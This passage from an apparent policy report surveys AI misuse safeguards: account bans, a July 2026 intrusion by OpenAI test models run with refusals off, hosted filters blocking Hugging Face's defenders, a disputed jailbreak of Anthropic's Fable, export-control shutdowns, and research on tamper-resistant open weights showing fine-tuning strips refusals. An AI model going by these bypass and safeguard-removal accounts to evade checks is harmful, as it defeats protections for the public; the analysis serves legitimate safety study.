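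Investigations also improve the filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared some of the intelligence with authorities and other companies.

The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. About 52,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. This rate doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. Not all the bans were for dangerous conduct, since using Claude from an unsupported country can also lead to one. For a study of hacking, Anthropic examined 832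 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to show the attackers' techniques.

### The Hugging Face lockout

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack, discovered in July 2026, that AI agents ran from start to finish. The agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

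The security team then wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. The team first tried leading hosted models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models.

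The team switched to GLM-5.2, ran it on the company's own machines, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had worked. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. It said that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sending its feedback to the providers.

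At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew which model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills with its production classifiers off and the models' refusals reduced, to measure the most they could do. In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Other filters delayed the defence, but OpenAI's were switched off for the models that attacked.

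OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its special-access programme for verified security teams, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. It did not say in its statement that it would loosen the filters for everyone else. In its current guidance, Anthropic still tells Fable users to expect frequent switches to a weaker model in routine security work. It directs defenders whose requests are also blocked on Opus to its own verification programme. These programmes help organisations that have already enrolled, but a company that has not enrolled when it discovers an intruder may not have time to apply.

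The lockout quickly became part of a political argument. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) adds that a ban on Chinese models would have taken away the one model that worked.

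Sacks is right about tasks that a downloadable model can already do. GLM-5.2 could analyse the log, so blocking that analysis elsewhere protected very little. When Anthropic studied the bypass that Amazon had reported, it found that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable. His argument does not apply to tasks that only the strongest hosted models can do.

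Anthropic has proposed a standard that would rate a jailbreak as less severe if existing tools, including weaker models, already gave people the same ability. Providers could apply that test to their filters and narrow them as downloadable models catch up. A filter still could not have determined whether Hugging Face was the victim or the attacker, but the distinction would have mattered less.

### What a third-party host could keep

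A user who downloads a model's weights gets none of the provider's filters or usage monitoring. The user can rebuild some of these safeguards, and a company that hosts the model for others can rebuild more.

| Layer | On a private copy | At a third-party host |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Only if the user runs one | The host can run its own |
| Probe on the model's activations | Only if the user trains or installs one | Possible, because the host runs the model |
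| Switching to a weaker model | Only if the user sets it up | Possible, if the host also offers a weaker model |
| Stored conversations | Only the user's own records | Possible, for the host's customers |
| Patterns across accounts | None | Only among the host's own customers |
| Bans | None | Possible, but only from that host |

Probes make filtering cheaper for a host. The host would have to train a new probe for each model, since every model has different activations, and would still need examples of harmful and harmless exchanges to train on. A firm that only resells access to another company's API cannot use probes unless the API supplies the activations, but it can still filter the text.

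Detecting misuse across accounts is hardest when several companies host the same model. If someone spreads requests evenly over five hosts, each sees only a fifth of them, and none can see the whole pattern unless the hosts share customer data. A closed model can also be available through several clouds, but its provider can make monitoring a condition of supplying it, as Anthropic did with Amazon. A host that can download a model's weights for free faces no such condition unless the licence imposes one.

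## Identity checks, restricted access and shutting a model off

Filters often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker, so some providers also check who the customer is. They base access on a person's identity documents or an organisation's standing, and they can withdraw it from one customer or from all customers at once. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two strongest models for everyone because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not identify them among its users.

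### Passports and selfies

Anthropic checks some users' identities through Persona, an identity-verification company. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it may request a check when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

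Those triggers are vague, and the company has also described them more narrowly. From 8 July 2026 its privacy policy allowed it to ask for a scan of a document, a selfie and a template of facial geometry (measurements for matching a face to a photograph). SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that this would affect only a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The check gave those users a way to appeal and keep their accounts. But the triggers on the help page go well beyond flagged accounts, so an ordinary user might still have to produce a passport.

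Persona holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Anthropic sets the deadline for deleting them, though its help page does not say what it is. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud detection, and a valid legal demand can force disclosure. Users have complained about Persona's retention policies and about Peter Thiel, an investor in both companies. SC Media reported these complaints but no leak or misuse.

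People cannot pass Anthropic's identity check if all they have is a photocopy, a driving licence stored on a phone, a temporary paper document, or a student or employee card. Others may pass and still lose their accounts, because Anthropic bans people under 18 and people who signed up from a country it does not serve.

Someone whose identity check fails can try again several times and then write to Anthropic. A banned user has to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic decides both kinds of case itself. Its help page has no figure for failed checks, so readers can't use it to judge how often the process shuts out people entitled to use the service.

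In April 2025 OpenAI also began verifying organisations that wanted some of its most advanced models through the API. A representative had to submit a government identity document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a series of company names. OpenAI also runs the access programme for verified security teams that it opened to Hugging Face after the July break-in.

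An identity document can prove a user's name but not their good intentions. A spy or a criminal can have a valid passport, or can pay somebody else to take the verification selfie. Identity checks do more to stop people who rely on having many accounts. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Moonshot would have been slower and more expensive to set up if each had needed a document and a matching face. The checks also make it easier to find someone who has misused a model, if the name is real.

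### Access for vetted organisations

Anthropic uses a stricter check for Claude Mythos, the version of its strongest model with fewer safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, it gives chosen organisations access to Mythos to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the US government on the first release of Mythos 5, which went to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Asianet Newsable reports that drug design is also a permitted use.

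Once a provider has vetted an organisation, it can spend much less effort guessing whether that organisation's requests are legitimate. For example, it can allow a request for attack code if it knows the request comes from a power company's security staff. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), Mike Britton, an executive at the security firm Abnormal AI, calls the controlled release of Mythos "the right model", as long as the controls stay disciplined over time. The provider still has to trust the organisation to monitor its employees and protect its passwords.

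Everyone outside the group has to use Fable with its filters, whatever the merits of their work. Even a government body with a good record may be refused access. ITPro later carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in who may use Mythos, so a foreign applicant may need approval from both Anthropic and the US government.

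### Checks by cloud companies

Anyone who can rent enough computing power can train a model, or run a downloaded one, without an AI provider's permission. Governments have therefore looked to cloud companies to check customers' identities too.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, much as banks do. According to Rapa and Evans (2024) in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, the aim was to stop foreign hackers from working through rented American computers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the proposal also covered the training of large AI models. Cloud companies would have to identify each customer's beneficial owners. The text in ETO AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* defines these as individuals who exercise substantial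 control over the customer or hold at least 25% of it.

The department took a different approach on 16 November 2026, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to AI chips. American law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips and take them home could therefore rent them in a third country. Data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses on this, according to Freshfields, another law firm. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to close that route.

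The rule works through chip sales. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres linked to work as a single unit count as one, and that the duty also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, before public consultation, with comments open until January 2027.

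Data centres and chip exporters must now carry out what the rule calls "robust due diligence on their customers". This includes tracing indirect ownership, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Unlike a selfie check, this due diligence concerns who owns a company, and it doesn't require anyone to ask how the company uses the chips. The London branch of a Chinese firm counts towards the limit, but a Chinese citizen who works for a French firm does not.

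"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, far more than anyone needs to run a downloaded model. Even Kimi K3's weights fit in the memory of 18 H100s, though running the model well would take a few more. The rule is aimed at companies that train large models or serve many users. A small group that rents a few machines to run an altered open-weight model falls far below the threshold, unless the data centre's other customers push the total over it.

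BIS used the same rule to repeal most of a Biden-era regulation, including the export category for model weights. But another American rule, in force since January 2026, puts a condition on weights. It lets exporters apply to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China if they check customers and guard against remote access (Baker McKenzie, 2026). According to Fenwick, exporters must also verify that buyers will not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone not already disclosed to BIS. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model trained on those chips, since nobody can list in advance everyone who will download it.

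### The shutdown of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

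Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order came from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It used export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's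 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because the order applied immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its document checks were not much help, because it asks only some users for identification and a driving licence usually does not show nationality. Users at business customers are even harder to check, because their requests arrive through an API. Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee might be using the model through an internal tool or an automated agent without logging in to Claude.

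Anthropic's other models stayed online while Fable remained suspended. Fable was reported to have come back on 18 June with nationality checks, but Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) withdrew that report as an error.

### The disputed bypass

On the day of the order, Anthropic described the bypass as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. On 30 June, it said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic maintained that this gave nobody a new ability, since even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration.

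Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. The Amazon researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and she argued that AI models need to be able to answer them.

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed people. One person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

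Anthropic's argument that the reported bypass did not make anyone more dangerous is stronger than the opposing one. Most of the evidence comes through the company, which ran the comparison tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. But the claim is easy to check, since several of the models it named remained publicly available throughout. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extremely strong.

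The official, though, had a different concern. Fable had Mythos's abilities behind a set of filters, and outsiders had found a gap in them within three days. Even if that gap was harmless, the next one might not be. That risk might have been a reason to pause the model while experts looked for more gaps. It is a weaker reason for an order based on nationality, since American citizens can misuse a jailbreak too.

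### The terms of return

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back for users worldwide the next day. International partners in Glasswing were then still waiting for Mythos.

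By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique. It also made several promises to the government:

- early access to powerful models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- advance copies of its reports on how attackers use its models
- staff and computing power for joint research

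Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by ITPro that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

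Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process and applies equally to its competitors. Paubox reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft its proposed standard for rating jailbreaks. The standard considers how much advantage a jailbreak gives over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's bypass would probably score low on the first measure and higher on ease of use. A shared score would give companies and officials a firmer basis for argument than they had in June, but it would not limit what a government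 can order.

### One switch for every customer

Judged only as a recall, the shutdown went well. Less than five hours after receiving the written order, Anthropic removed a model that it said served hundreds of millions of people. No customer had to install anything, and nobody could keep using the old version. If criminals really had gained access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, that speed would have mattered a great deal. A recall stops people from getting more answers from the model, though it cannot take back the ones they already have.

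The same switch cut off people nobody suspected of anything. American citizens lost Fable for almost three weeks, although the order did not apply to them. Organisations in Glasswing, which Anthropic had vetted, lost Mythos for at least two weeks while repairing their software. Companies that had built Fable into their products had to redirect requests to another model, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to check confidentiality promises and industry rules first. All these customers had chosen to depend on Anthropic, but the decision that cut them off began with officials they had no agreement with.

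Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world were now wary of relying on hosted models that could disappear from the global market. That is one executive's impression, and his firm sells security products, but the risk he describes continued after 30 June. Bove lists another possible government shutdown among the threats to Anthropic's plans to go public.

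If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have let Americans keep Fable and shut it off only for everyone else. Credentials that prove a single fact without revealing a name could make this possible with little loss of privacy. But the checks would not have helped customers in Berlin or Nairobi. They might also make such an order more tempting, because the government could single out foreigners without disrupting American businesses or depriving Anthropic of its customers at home.

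A business can reduce the risk of losing access to a model by testing a second one in advance and keeping it ready. A hosted model from another provider helps if the problem affects only one provider. A downloaded model also helps if a government acts against several providers at once, although the best downloadable models are some months behind the best hosted ones.

### Copies that no order reaches

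Identity checks and recalls don't work on a downloaded copy of a model, because nobody has to log in to use it. If the order of 12 June had concerned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then OpenAI, Hugging Face and the cloud companies could have stopped offering the model, but the copies on private machines would have kept working. The order would have achieved even less against a Chinese model, because the developer is outside American jurisdiction.

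Checking people before they download a model does not solve this, because the developer checks them only once. An approved researcher may later change jobs or lose a laptop. With a hosted model, the provider can review the same researcher's access every day.

Companies that rent out computers can still check the identity of some users of open-weight models, refuse some customers and cut others off. The November rule pushes the largest data centres to find out who owns their customers. These measures don't affect people with suitable hardware at home or in the office, and a customer whom one host turns away can take the same weights to another.

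A developer that wants to be able to recall a model therefore has to decide that before it publishes the weights. Bills that would require developers to be able to shut a model down face the same limit, because an open-weight developer can shut down only the copies on its own servers.

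## Refusals in downloadable models and attempts to make them permanent

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so a downloaded model will refuse a request for nerve-agent instructions without a provider's involvement, as long as its owner doesn't change the weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive deliberate changes to the weights. If they succeeded, refusals would no longer depend on a central operator restricting access to the weights. In independent tests, most of the protection has been lost.

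### Why more training can undo a refusal

A language model gains most of its abilities in its first and longest stage of training. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It mainly changes when the model uses an ability and leaves the ability in place.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They gave one model the ability to count how often a certain letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the new training strings, the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first, so the model could get every answer right by still counting the first letter and adding that number.

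In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning rarely changed a model's existing abilities. Instead, it usually added a small adjustment to their output, which the researchers call a "wrapper". The wrapper often occupied only a few weights, and the old behaviour returned when the researchers removed it. A little further training could also bring back an ability that seemed lost.

In a model that refuses dangerous chemistry questions, f is its knowledge of chemistry and g turns certain answers into refusals. An attacker who retrains the model only has to remove g, because the model already knows the chemistry. This also explains how honest users lose refusals by accident. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts, nothing in that training preserves g, so the model may refuse less often as it gets better at contract work.

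The evidence from such small models is suggestive but not conclusive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that fine-tuning sometimes adds new abilities, which a thin wrapper would not explain, and called for more research. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, still uses the wrapper idea to explain why safety training is fragile.

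### Two ways to resist tampering

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by which of the two they try to prevent. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let it learn the behaviour, but try to make its general abilities collapse as it does.

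Neither approach can withstand unlimited effort. An attacker who can afford to train a new model from scratch does not need to alter an existing one. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning too burdensome to be worthwhile.

### Early attempts: unlearning and representation noising

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model. The simplest method adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting text on that subject. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's other abilities roughly unchanged.

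Representation noising, a 2024 method, pushes a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) for harmful material towards random noise, so that a later attacker has less structure to build on.

Unlearning can stop a model from producing forbidden material while leaving it easy to retrain. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that unlearning controls the model's current outputs, whereas a retraining attack depends on how readily the weights can change. They give a mathematical example of two models that produce identical outputs but learn forbidden material at different speeds.

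They also tested four unlearning methods on a small model by fine-tuning it afterwards on facts about a set of authors. One method had cut the model's score for reproducing such facts to 0.032, but the fine-tuning raised it to 0.257. The model had never learned the facts before the fine-tuning, so the rise came from new learning, which unlearning had done little to block.

### Training against a simulated attacker

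Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the attacker part of the training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. It then searches for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

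Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model. L_TR is a penalty that is high when the attacked model does what the attacker wants, and E is the average over several kinds of simulated attack. L_retain is a penalty for lost usefulness, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

The training has two levels. At the inner level, the simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. At the outer level, the defender measures how much the attacker recovered and adjusts the original model so that the next attack will recover less and the model will stay useful. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times for knowledge of weapons.

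The usefulness penalty has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = prediction error + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

Both parts use harmless text. The first keeps the model good at predicting that text. The second penalizes any drift in the model's activations, h, from those produced by θ₀, the weights before TAR began.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's error large, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back, because the model had learned to disrupt only the start. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that after an attack the model spread its predictions evenly over many possible words.

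They tested the result with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | Unlearning (RMU), after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
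| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The attacks almost completely reversed RMU, a leading unlearning method, while TAR kept scores close to what guessing would produce. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the method was weaker against some attacks that differed from those used in training, but thought later work could easily fix this.

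### TamperBench

By 2026 there were dozens of proposed defences, and their developers had tested them against different attacks with different measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort an ordinary business might do, six were fine-tuning on harmful material, and one disturbed the model's activations while it ran. Sixteen of the models had no special defence, and the other five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had hardened and published.

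An automatic judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A second test measured general knowledge and reasoning. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general score by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that make a model look dangerous but damage it too badly to be of much practical help to a criminal. Without the limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

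Every model had at least one serious weakness. The worst attack on each raised its harmfulness above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also increased harmfulness, but by less.

Among the five hardened models, TAR did best against the worst attack, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But its general score was only about 0.18 before anyone tampered with it, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

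Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. On two of the models, four defences changed average harmfulness under malicious attack by at most 0.04. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general abilities, yet harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

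Most of these models are small, but preliminary tests at 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 or more, so moderate size does not protect a model. The benchmark covers only defences that strengthen refusals, not the filtering of training data.

### Do the newer defences hold?

To test what happens when an attacker persists, Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defences to four models and ran the same harmful fine-tuning at three intensities. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1, at the highest intensity, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

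One combination did hold, the 2025 defence VAA on the Zephyr model. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary one. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence published in 2026, did worse on the same model. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker lost some quality but kept a working model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one set of harmful examples, so small differences between defences mean little.

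Three defences from the summer and autumn of 2026 report gains, but neither TamperBench nor Zloczower and colleagues tested them.

*PATCHER.* *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper way to simulate long attacks. The defender runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses that change many times while training the model to stay safe. The training minimises

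α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the model's error on safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked and the untouched model. In the tests, the attacker trained for 2,000 steps, much longer than the simulated one, and PATCHER still cut harmful answers sharply when the attacker's data resembled the defender's.

In gradient sealing, Li and colleagues train a throwaway copy of the model on sample material to find the points in the network through which it would learn forbidden knowledge. They then push those points in the original model into a range where they pass on almost no learning signal. This resisted retraining better than the unlearning methods they compared it with, but an earlier experiment of theirs suggests a limit. When they completely blocked learning through the most important tenth of the channels in each layer, the model's gain in forbidden knowledge fell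 by only about 24%, because most of the learning took other routes.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small component that blocks the learning signal from harmful examples while users fine-tune the rest of the model. The method works only if the component stays in place, so the researchers designed it for a "partially protected" release in which the provider controls that part. This may suit some developers, but the safeguard still depends on an operator, and tamper resistance was supposed to remove that dependence.

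### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

The developer of an open-weight model must choose a defence before release. An attacker can then study the finished model and choose the data, the method and how long to train. A test that repeats the attack the developer used when training the defence doesn't account for those choices.

PATCHER's own results show how much they matter. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after an attack, for one of the study's three sets of requests.

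| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the source used in the defender's training | 56.0 | 18.2 |
| A second source | 70.4 | 37.1 |
| A third source | 76.1 | 71.4 |

The defence blocked most attacks in the first row but made little difference with data from the third source, so the first row alone would be misleading. TAR's results also vary. It was the strongest method in its developers' tests and gave a modest benefit in some of TamperBench's. In the PATCHER comparison, however, it did worse than ordinary safety training, with 91.2% of requests succeeding on the first row's data.

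The length of the attack also matters. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used attacks of different intensities to try to restore biosecurity knowledge to defended models. TAR held for 510 steps against the gentlest attack. Against four stronger ones, the TAR model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly within about 130 steps, and models with representation noising reached that level in 40 or fewer. Casper and colleagues found that, across the field, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but outside testers had confirmed only several hundred steps at best.

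Li and colleagues' definition makes such claims easier to check. An attack succeeds if the altered model's forbidden ability exceeds a threshold ε_f while its general ability stays above a second threshold ε_u. A defence works against a stated class of attacks if none of them succeeds and the defended model has lost no more than ε_r of its general ability at release. The class of attacks needs the most careful reading, because a developer can make almost any defence pass by defining that class narrowly.

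A credible claim would therefore state:

- the attacker's budget, including the length of each attack and the number of variations tried
- the data the attacker had, and whether it came from sources the defender had never used
- the kinds of modification tested, since merging, compressing or pruning a model can also weaken its safeguards
- the loss of general ability, both at release and after the attack
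- the result of the same attacks on an undefended copy

As a hypothetical example, a developer might report that 40 variations of each of nine attacks, at up to $5,000 apiece and with unfamiliar data, never raised harmfulness above 0.2 without lowering the model's general score by a tenth. An outside laboratory could check this claim. It could also double the budget to see whether the result changed, a test that Zloczower and colleagues borrow from earlier research on attacks against AI.

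Developers of leading open-weight models seldom publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Without such tests, a developer is safest assuming that somebody will soon run the model without its refusals.

### What resistance costs legitimate users

People download models partly to change them. A hospital might fine-tune one on poisoning cases, and a security team might want fewer refusals when it analyses attack code. In both cases the training data resembles what an attacker would use. A defence that blocks attackers may also block the hospital and the security team or, in the self-destruction designs, damage their models.

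The best-documented drawback is that the model loses general ability before anyone modifies it, as happened with TAR. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) warns of a similar loss when developers build safety in from the first stage of training, although that safety survives later fine-tuning better.

There is much less evidence on whether a hardened model can still learn new, harmless things. PATCHER's developers found that the defence did not reduce accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but school mathematics is an easy case because it is nothing like the material the defence blocks. Li and colleagues' definition requires a model to keep its existing abilities, but not to remain able to learn new ones. TamperBench included harmless fine-tuning, but it measured harmfulness and general ability, not success at the new task.

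SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, slows all learning by design, so it hinders training on a hospital's data as much as on a criminal's. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, and the largest safe step is roughly 1/L, where L measures how sharply the model's error curves as the weights change. SpecDef enlarges certain numbers inside the model to make L very high, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. The model behaves as before, but fine-tuning has to use such small steps that the model barely learns.

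Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore normal training speed, though this makes the model proportionally larger. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. These defences could therefore mainly hinder honest users who lack the skill to undo them.

Users who want to keep a model's refusals can also mix safety examples into the new training data or keep the new weights close to the old ones. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses both methods, each of which involves a trade-off between safety and what the model gains from the training. Users of these methods can choose the balance themselves instead of having a developer set it for everyone by hardening the weights.

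A modest defence may still be worth having for a developer whose main worry is customers who weaken a model without noticing. CRL, one of the five hardened models in TamperBench, was no better than the undefended model against malicious attacks. But after harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, and the two had about the same general score before tampering.

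## Controls built into AI chips

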